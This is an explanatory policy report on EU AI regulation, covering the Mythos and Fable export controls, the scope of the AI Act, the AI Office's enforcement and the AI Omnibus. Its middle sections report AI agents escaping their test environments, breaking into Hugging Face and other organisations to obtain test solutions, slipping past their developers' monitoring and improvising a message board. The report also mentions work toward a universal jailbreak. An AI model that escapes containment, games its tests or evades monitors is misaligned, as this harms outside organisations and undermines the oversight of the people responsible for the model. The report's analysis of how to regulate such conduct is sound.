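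The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for what it called "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both products, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

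According to a letter that DW describes, Anthropic agreed to Lutnick's terms, which required it to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the American government, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. European customers therefore got back a slightly more restrictive product, on terms that no European had negotiated.

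Lutnick's order did little practical damage in Europe. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have depended on it yet, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, European companies would have lost software that their staff used every day.

### How ENISA got in

ENISA had never had access to Claude Mythos, although The Next Web counted it among the organisations that the order cut off. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). Two more months of talks followed, mostly about how far ENISA could use the model. Meanwhile, Anthropic was coordinating with the American government on which foreign partners to readmit to Glasswing.

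On 10 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it received within about a week of the model's 3 September release. It had waited five months for Mythos after the first announcement, and three months after the offer.

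ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration the agency received, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The configuration matters because the same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on which filters are switched on.

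ENISA joined these tests as a partner in a company's programme, and the power to evaluate models belongs to the Commission. The Next Web therefore overstates the AI Act's role when it presents the tests as an early example of the Act at work. A partner wants to find the holes in its own software, and a licence for that defensive use may rule out the experiments a regulator wants. Those experiments would measure how well the model attacks other people's software and how easily a criminal could remove its safeguards.

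Developers can also withdraw voluntary access. The British institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June release and made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. In September, Anthropic excluded the institute from pre-release testing of a model for the first time, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had no legal means of objecting.

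### Does the AI Act cover a model withheld from Europe?

The Commission's authority over Mythos depends on whether Anthropic had placed it on the EU market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that, for finished AI systems, Article 2 mentions both placing on the market and "putting into service", which can include a company's own use. For models, it mentions only placing on the market. The Act's preamble adds that a provider's obligations should apply "once" the model is on the market. On this reading, the Commission had no authority over Mythos Preview in April.

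The Commission nevertheless acted as if it had some. According to a Courthouse News report relayed by Tech Jacks Solutions, it asked about the model's systemic risks under the Act even though Anthropic had not released it. On 7 July, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stated that providers must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before placing them on the EU market. Sioli was more careful at the May hearing. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that she hoped Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code of Practice, would have taken every precaution in the Code if and when it released Mythos to the general public.

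These statements are consistent with the rule on placing on the market. A provider must do its safety work before release, but EU law requires that work only if the provider releases the model in the EU. Similarly, a carmaker must crash-test a car before selling it in Europe, but European law doesn't apply to a car it sells only in Texas. But product law protects the people who use a product, while a hacking model endangers people who don't use it. A criminal in Texas could use Mythos to shut down a hospital in Lyon even if Anthropic had no customers in France.

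Anthropic's signature on the Code doesn't close this gap, because the Code can't create duties for a model that the Act doesn't cover. The Code also recommends much of what Anthropic did. GGI's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* notes that the Code's suggested safeguards include staged access and vetted users. Europeans could fairly object, however, to Anthropic's choice of whom to vet.

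Farrell, who works for the think tank Pour Demain, argues that the Act reaches further and applies from the initial training run if the provider plans to release the model in the EU. He bases this on the preamble, which refers to systemic risks along a model's "entire lifecycle" and mentions offensive cyber abilities. This reading would stop a provider from hiding its work until launch day, but it depends on proving that the provider planned an EU release. Anthropic had said that it hoped eventually to offer "Mythos-level capabilities" to all users, which it could do, and later did, with a different model.

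The Commission had two other possible arguments in the spring. First, essential internal use can count as placing a model on the market, so the Act might have covered Anthropic if it relied on Mythos to build or run the models it sold in Europe. Second, supply to selected customers can count, because the Act's definition includes any supply for use on the EU market in the course of business, even free of charge. Glasswing eventually grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO. If Anthropic supplied Mythos commercially to even one of them for use in the EU, it had arguably placed the model on the market.

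The Commission's case became much stronger on 9 June, when Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was "available everywhere" and that Mythos 5 was the same underlying model. Since the Commission treats everything built on one large training run as the same model, Anthropic placed the model behind Mythos 5 on the EU market by selling Fable 5 there. Anthropic could reply that it didn't offer Europeans the version without cyber safeguards. But the Code calls for signatories to test the version with the fewest safeguards, which for cyberattacks means something very close to Mythos 5.

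The suspension three days later probably didn't end Anthropic's duties either, because a model is placed on the market when it is first supplied, and a later interruption doesn't undo that. No court has ruled on any of this. Mythos 5.1, which The Next Web describes as a restricted version with different safeguards, may well count as the same model too. A developer that wanted to keep its strongest model out of the Act's reach would have to train it separately, give it to nobody in Europe, and not use it in any way essential to the products it sells there.

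### What the August powers would have changed

In May, Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. If those powers had already applied in April, the Commission could have demanded Anthropic's test results for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could have answered that the model wasn't on the EU market. The Commission would then have had to fine the company and defend its reading of the Act in court, probably for years. The powers would have strengthened its negotiating position, since few companies want to be the test case, but they wouldn't have given it quick access to the model.

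The powers would have mattered more after 9 June, because the Commission could have demanded the records behind Fable 5's safety claims and, if the records were insufficient, asked to test the model without its filters. According to Lawfare, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The talks in San Francisco were much the same, except that Anthropic could leave them without risking a fine.

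From 12 to 30 June, however, a European demand for access would have conflicted with the American order. Anthropic would have broken American law by letting the AI Office's staff use Mythos 5, and risked a European fine by refusing. Because its headquarters, managers and much of its staff are in the United States, it would have obeyed the American order. The Commission could have tried to appoint independent American experts to run the tests in the United States, but the Commerce Department might not have let them send their findings to Brussels.

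It is hard to tell how much the new powers contributed to ENISA's access. Anthropic made its offer two months before they took effect, although it knew they were coming. ENISA got access within six weeks of 2 August, after a summer of slow talks. But by then the export controls had also ended, and OpenAI had given ENISA its newest model, which made Anthropic look uncooperative. The Commission has not said which factor was decisive. The powers probably helped to finish a negotiation that political pressure and a competitor's offer had started.

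The EU will need a secure place to test the next model and people who can test it. In its July plan, the Commission promised a European evaluation capacity, to start work in 2027, and guidance on how European organisations can get structured access to advanced models. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. Staff will be harder to find, because few people who could work at Anthropic will accept the AI Office's terms. Farrell points out that Britain pays its technical experts about twice a normal civil service salary, while the AI Office hires its technology specialists on contracts that it renews yearly, for six years at most.

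### Two separate weaknesses

The dispute over access and the export order were different problems, though many European politicians treated both as dependence on the United States. In the access dispute, the problem was that a regulator that can't inspect a model doesn't know what the model could do to Europeans. Full inspection rights would not have kept Fable 5 running in Europe on 12 June, and companies and ministries that can lose a service overnight don't know whether they will be able to work the next day. Even with a guaranteed supply of Fable 5, the AI Office would have learned nothing about its dangers.

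The most thorough European response to the order was *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body. It focused on access to American technology and called the suspension the arrival of a "kill switch". The Council cited earlier cases in which Europeans or others had lost access to American software, including that of a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States had sanctioned. It doubted that Washington would cut off ordinary office software or cloud hosting on a large scale or for long. But it concluded that the American government now treats the best language models as strategic assets, and that every organisation should assess what it would do if it lost access to one.

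The Council wants European governments to buy European technology and make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. It wants enough public computing power for European developers, including a share of the time on the supercomputers Jupiter in Germany and Alice Recoque in France. It also hopes to recruit the foreign engineers at American companies whom the order had barred from using their own employer's models. Above all, it warns Europe against building only applications and leaving the underlying models to others. The Council concedes that data centres in France would not have stopped the order, because an American company must obey its government wherever its servers are. The data centres might still give France some leverage in negotiations.

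Most of these measures would make a second order less harmful, and the simplest, a tested plan for switching models, is cheap enough to start at once. But they wouldn't let European regulators inspect American models. Even if the French developer Mistral built a model as capable as Mythos, many Europeans would still use Claude, criminals could still use American models to attack European hospitals, and the AI Office would still depend on Anthropic's cooperation or its own legal powers to find out what those models can do. The Commission's July plan rightly lists evaluating models, gaining access to them and building European ones as separate tasks.

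Building models would help inspection indirectly. People learn to test frontier models mostly by working on them, and the Council notes that France has hardly any jobs designing or evaluating such models outside a few companies. A European alternative would also make it easier for the Commission to restrict an American model, because customers could switch to the European one.

The two aims conflict over openness. The Council defends open-weight models, which no government can switch off, and it suspects that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to keep the technology to themselves. The Commission wanted to see Mythos because it took those dangers seriously. No American order could cut off a European equivalent with downloadable weights, but the AI Office couldn't recall it either, even if it were as good at hacking as the British tests indicate Mythos is.

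## The escaped AI agents and the AI Office's first enforcement

In July 2026, while the Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies were testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents got out of their test environments and attacked the systems without any criminal directing them.

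OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer networks. Two of them, including its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, as Stan reports. They were trying to get the solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the other case, a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

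The EU learned of the incidents mainly from the companies. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. An anonymous web report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the public knew.

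The Act relies on this kind of disclosure, but a company can report only what it has noticed. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters relays a conference talk in which OpenAI staff said their monitoring system had missed the agents' preparations. The staff found out roughly two months later, through an unrelated outage.

### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose company represents AI providers in the EU. Virkkunen confirmed that same week, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used the powers for the first time.

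More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. The Commission sent its safety questions to a smaller group, some of the developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name them, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions dozens of companies, a count that probably includes both the copyright and safety requests.

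In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers protect their models and buildings so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Other questions covered how much access outside testers get, what the company does with their safety recommendations, and how developers monitor the use of a model after release. The question about closed environments is the most relevant to the July incidents. Monitoring customers would not have prevented them, because no customer was involved.

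Each document was titled "Simple request for information", a term from EU competition law. In competition cases, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer and can then issue a decision requiring it to answer. The AI Act seems somewhat stricter. Euractiv reports that companies must answer a formal request, but that the Commission would send a second one before fining a company for not answering. A developer could therefore delay for some weeks at little risk.

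### The questions about the escapes

OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews, as cited by Constantin. A German news report, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), says the requests had been made by 9 October, the day the Scientific Panel held its special meeting on loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel has contributed questions since that meeting, so at least some questions must have been sent later.

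The Commission asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. This request goes further than the duty to report incidents. Under that duty, a company can decide that an escape was not serious enough to report, but it cannot leave one out on those grounds when the Commission asks for all of them. A false or incomplete answer is itself punishable.

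In late November the Brussels news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. Most of the questions Uuk lists from this report match the ones above, so the report may describe the October requests rather than new ones. One question that doesn't match concerned reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers supervise agents partly by reading the reasoning the agents write as they work. If that text stops reflecting what an agent is doing, developers lose one of their main ways to notice an escape, and the AI Office loses the evidence it would later ask for.

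OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore used only its mildest power, which is to request information.

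| Step | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Informal talks and voluntary documents | Yes, since 2025 |
| Request for information | Yes, in August and October |
| Second request, with a fine for silence | No known case |
| Formal investigation | Reportedly in preparation |
| Testing a model under the Act's access power | No |
| Binding commitments, or a request to reduce a risk | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | No |
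| Fine | No |

The Commission has moved quickly for a European regulator. Its competition cases against technology companies have typically taken years, but in this case it went from having no powers to preparing two investigations in about four months. That is still slow compared with the industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ten days after the first requests, so the Office is partly examining precautions that OpenAI took with an older generation of models. The Office's question about later changes helps to address this, provided that someone checks the answers.

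### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

The Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", and OpenAI's conduct shows how much this duty depends on how that term is interpreted. On 11 September independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

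OpenAI may have been within its rights. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Misuse of a German website hardly fits. Even the Hugging Face attack fits only on a broad reading, for example as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data protection rules if the agents reached personal data.

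The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it names serious cybersecurity breaches, but it doesn't define how serious a breach must be either. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for developers in doubtful cases. Its template for incident reports states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. In early September the Commission also warned developers to take the duty to report seriously.

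On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had acted unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission's warning may have contributed, but embarrassment explains these steps at least as well as European law does. Outsiders had exposed the RubyGems case five days earlier, and current and former employees of AI companies were publicly voicing their own concerns.

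A better rule would have providers send the AI Office a short notice of every escape, and a full report only when someone has suffered damage. An escape shows that the developer's containment doesn't work, even if the agent does nothing harmful. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. Both July incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from a test.

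Küsters, who works for the German think tank CEP, thinks it probably doesn't. He argues that the exemption applies because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He also argues that the duty to report serious incidents concerns models already on the market, so there is no clear channel for reporting an escape like this one to the AI Office. He calls the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release.

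There are good reasons for the exemption. Without it, a university training an experimental model would need the same paperwork as a company selling one, even though nobody outside its laboratory could use the model. Safety testing also depends on letting models try dangerous things. A developer that risked a fine whenever a test went wrong might run easier tests, and so know less about its model at release.

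However, this reading is weaker in OpenAI's case. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Küsters mentions only the unreleased model. Article 2(8) covers testing before release, so it does not apply to a test of a model that customers can already buy.

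The Commission can extend this argument to the unreleased model. If that model came from the same large training run as Sol, the Commission's guidelines would count both as one model already on the market. If OpenAI trained it separately, the argument would fail. Outsiders don't know which is true, but the AI Office can ask OpenAI.

The Act's safety duties support the same conclusion. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and "development" would mean little if the exemption covered everything that happens before release. The Code is more explicit, directing signatories to begin assessing risks during training and to secure their systems against the model itself. Stanciuc reports, again citing Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission is considering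 this interpretation.

The Commission can therefore argue that a company selling a powerful model in Europe must have adequate security and risk assessment, and that the escape is evidence that OpenAI didn't. This doesn't require the Commission to claim that it regulates tests. The argument is strongest if OpenAI used the same staff, software and precautions for released and unreleased models.

Article 2(8) does not, however, exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data on whether the system complies with the Act. An agent that attacks a functioning company is certainly outside the laboratory, but OpenAI intended a closed test. The Commission would have to argue that an accidental test in the real world should count because it endangers outsiders at least as much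 as a planned one. Counting accidental tests is sensible policy but a strained reading of the definition.

### What a court would have to decide

If the Commission fined either company, the EU's courts would have to establish when each model involved was on the European market. For OpenAI, they would need to determine when Sol became available in Europe and how it relates to the unreleased model. For Anthropic, they would need to determine which Claude model the company was testing and whether Europeans could already use it. The judges would then have to decide whether an attack on an outside company is still part of a "testing activity" or a separate event that began during one.

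They would also have to reconcile Article 2(8) with the word "development" in Article 55. A court could do so by holding that the exemption for a model ends once its provider releases it, and that the provider is then also responsible for risks from the model's earlier development. This reading would give both provisions a meaning, but it would not cover a model that never reaches the market, however dangerous its tests are.

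OpenAI could also defend itself on timing. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, when the Commission could not yet impose fines, and Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that the weak security or risk assessment continued into August, or that a company's reply to its questions was incomplete.

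On the available facts, the Commission has a good case that the Hugging Face incident falls within the Act because of Sol. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Maarten Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), similarly concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel, so he is not a detached observer, but the second half of that conclusion reflects poorly on the Act. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, trained it from scratch and never sold it in Europe, the same attack would probably have been outside the AI Office's reach.

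When Stan wrote in August that the Commission could now evaluate models before release, she was assuming an answer to this dispute. The Commission can ask a provider that already sells models in Europe about its next one, but it is unsettled whether it can insist on testing that model. The Commission's legal authority is therefore weakest when the *knowledge* test matters most, just after a developer has discovered what a model can do and before anyone outside has seen it.

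### Thirty-six people and their tasks

The AI Office's roughly 40 safety staff have to read the safety frameworks and reports of every provider of a systemic-risk model, process incident reports, judge whether providers have tested properly, and run the Office's own evaluations. Since August they have also had to assess answers to formal requests. If each of the two investigations occupied five members of the 36-person evaluation unit, more than a quarter of the unit would be working on them.

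Incidents caused by agents also produce a lot of evidence. The intruder at Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An official who spent one minute on each record would need 283 hours, or about 35 working days. Software can do most of the sorting, but someone would still need to know what to search for and have OpenAI's records of what happened before the agents got out.

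For some of this work, expertise matters more than the number of staff. One person who has built a closed test environment can probably spot a weak one faster than ten lawyers. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation, Mätzler reports. It also buys outside help, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Contractors work well for tasks the Office can plan, such as building a test for cyber offence and running it on each new model. They are less useful in a sudden investigation, because the Office needs its own experts to decide what to ask and whether to believe the reply.

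Judging by Mätzler's account, the Office has used its staff reasonably well so far. He found its supervision very cooperative before August, and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have their documents, their European representative and their approach to the Code in place. Written questions also suit a small regulator, because officials can draft a request in a few days and the companies must then do most of the work. The more demanding part for the Office begins when the answers arrive, and it reached that point only this autumn.

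### The Scientific Panel as a source of expertise

The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office part-time access to people it could hardly recruit on its own contracts. The 60 members serve renewable 24-month terms, and most work in universities. The European Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the Code's safety chapter, and several people whose job is testing frontier models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

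So far the panel has worked as an adviser. At its special meeting in October, it also discussed AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and whether people can still monitor new models. Its members have probably made the most difference through their questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. A specialist knows, for example, to ask about attempted escapes as well as successful ones. On 23 November the AI Office briefed the members on its first enforcement actions, and they discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Nearly six months after their appointment, they were still planning much of that work.

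The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, which allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert must name the provider and set out the facts and reasons, and a simple majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 members if all 60 vote. A request that the Commission seek information from a provider needs the support of only one third of the members, or 20 people.

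No alert is publicly known. The AI Office would have learned nothing new from one about the July incidents, since it had already heard from the companies. An alert could still have helped the Commission, because a provider would find it harder to call an evaluation disproportionate if 31 independent experts had voted for the alert. It would also put pressure on the Commission to act, since the Commission would have to explain any inaction to Parliament. But an alert could not extend the Act to a model that Article 2(8) exempts.

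The panel's independence is hard to ensure because people who understand frontier models well have usually worked with the companies that make them. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which in November became one of the outside assessors embedded at OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave a panel that knew much less. According to the European Commission, the regulation that set up the panel instead requires members to declare their interests publicly, so that outsiders can check who advised on which company. This is probably the right compromise, as long as members stay out of cases that involve their own clients.

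### Is the existing law enough?

Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that European officials, asked in October whether the Act could protect Europeans, pointed out that it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told an audience in Dublin that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps. She had made almost the same promise on 1 September.

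The officials are right about the formal powers, and nothing in the Act prevents the Commission from testing GPT-5.6 Sol next week. Their answer is weaker on unreleased models, where the Commission might lose in court, and it doesn't address the shortage of people to check companies' claims.

In their November open letter, the civil society groups accept that the law is adequate and ask the EU to use it. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with every further step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that capable systems have already attacked European IT systems, which the Commission was still questioning the companies about. Taking every step regardless of the answers would be a mistake, since the Commission has little reason to withdraw a model if the company has repaired its test environment and disclosed everything. But evaluation should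 come before punishment. The Office could test Sol now, while it reads the replies, to learn whether OpenAI's description of the model is accurate.

This summer's evidence best supports the letter's other demand, that the EU verify companies' claims. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI had explained it, independent researchers revealed the RubyGems case, and OpenAI's own monitoring missed what its agents were preparing. An answer to the question about "every" escape is therefore only as reliable as the company's monitoring. The Office could choose twenty test runs at random, demand the complete logs and have its contractors look for escapes the company had not listed. If they found none, the Office would have some reason to trust the rest of the reply.

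Fines under the AI Act go to the public budget, so they would not compensate a European company that an escaped agent has attacked. The company must rely mostly on national law, and the evidence it needs is on the developer's servers. A proposed directive on liability for damage caused by AI would have made it easier for injured parties to obtain evidence and to prove that an AI system had caused their loss, but in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Axel Voss, the German conservative MEP responsible for it in Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake.

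Küsters proposes that the Commission use the Code, guidance or a dedicated mechanism to clarify how companies must report serious incidents from tests before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on scheduled ones. They look for the cause rather than someone to punish, which makes engineers more willing to talk. The AI Office would find this hard to imitate, because it would be asking the same people to describe their mistakes frankly and to provide evidence that could support a fine. A separate investigating body could avoid that conflict, but it would compete with the Office for the same few experts and would need a legal right to see the logs of a test in California.

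## The AI Omnibus and the fine on X

The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic have placed little burden on the two companies. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a far greater burden, and the companies, their European customers and the American government would probably all resist it. Two earlier disputes give some idea of how the EU would respond. Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's next duties after European companies asked for more time, but the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X despite American objections.

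### From the Draghi report to a new law

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on Europe's competitiveness. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that such rules hold back young companies in particular. One of his examples was the AI Act's upper tier for models, because some leading models had already passed its computing threshold. A year later he called for a pause in the Act's next stage, the duties for high-risk systems. Such systems are finished products that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component in a medical device.

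In July 2025 the companies behind "Stop the Clock" asked for a delay to both the high-risk rules and the model rules. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, told reporters there would be no pause. On 19 November, in the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed a delay after all, but only for the high-risk rules.

Under that proposal, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the Council kept only the final dates. Fixed dates help companies plan, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early. Mondaq reports that lawmakers had expected to reach a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about the list of regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial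 intelligence* (2026), members approved the compromise on 16 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets these dates:

| Rule | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
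| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments where companies can try out new AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
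| Commission's enforcement powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The postponement may last longer than these dates suggest. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the system has to comply only once its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling more units of the same type. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that doesn't meet the Act's requirements, provided the developer first sold it by November 2027 and hasn't changed it much since. Most software changes too often for this to last, but a machine with built-in AI may stay the same for a decade. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

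Lawmakers also changed the content of some rules. They removed machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

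On other points, Parliament and the Council were stricter than the Commission. The Commission had wanted to stop making providers register systems they claim are exempt from the high-risk rules, but lawmakers kept the requirement. They also set the deadline for companies to start marking AI-generated content two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

### The ban on sexual images

Lawmakers added the ban on sexual images to the Commission's proposal after people used Musk's chatbot Grok to undress others in photographs, around the turn of the year. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell an AI system in the EU for making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers a general image generator, even if it was built for other purposes, when it predictably produces such pictures and its provider has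 no reasonable safeguards against them.

Users break the ban only if they set out to make such images. Cartoons and medical uses with consent remain legal. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That percentage is more than twice the one for breaches of the model rules.

### More work for the AI Office

The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of finished AI systems: those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok inside X. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

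The Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until a company cooperates. An inspection of OpenAI's Dublin office about ChatGPT might well turn up documents about the model behind it. The European Parliament and Council allow the Office to use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act includes the rules on models, so the Office could argue that it may use such documents in a case about the model. It would still have to show that the inspection was really about ChatGPT.

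The new powers also give the Office more work. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. The Office can recover the costs of its supervision from companies that break the rules, but only after it has done the work.

The duties on frontier models hardly changed. In the chapter on general-purpose models, lawmakers amended only one paragraph, on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer use a formal legal act to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Instead, it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The 10^25 threshold that Draghi criticised, the safety duties and the fines all remain.

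The model rules were easier to defend than the high-risk rules because they had already applied for a year, and the Code of Practice gave companies the practical guidance that was missing for high-risk systems. They also affect few European companies directly, though Mistral objected to them. By contrast, thousands of manufacturers, banks and employers across Europe would have had to comply with the high-risk rules that summer.

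### Repair or retreat?

The European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay, both of them real problems: the standards were late, and national authorities were set up late. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and to use good-quality training data, for example, but it doesn't define how accurate or how good. Standards are supposed to turn these requirements into tests, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies were due to deliver the standards in 2025 and missed the deadline. The Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

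The member states were late too. In March 2026, most were still missing from the Commission's list of contact points. Some high-risk products need a certificate from an independent testing body, which a national authority must first approve. In a country without such an authority, a developer with a fully compliant medical device could have found no local body able to certify it.

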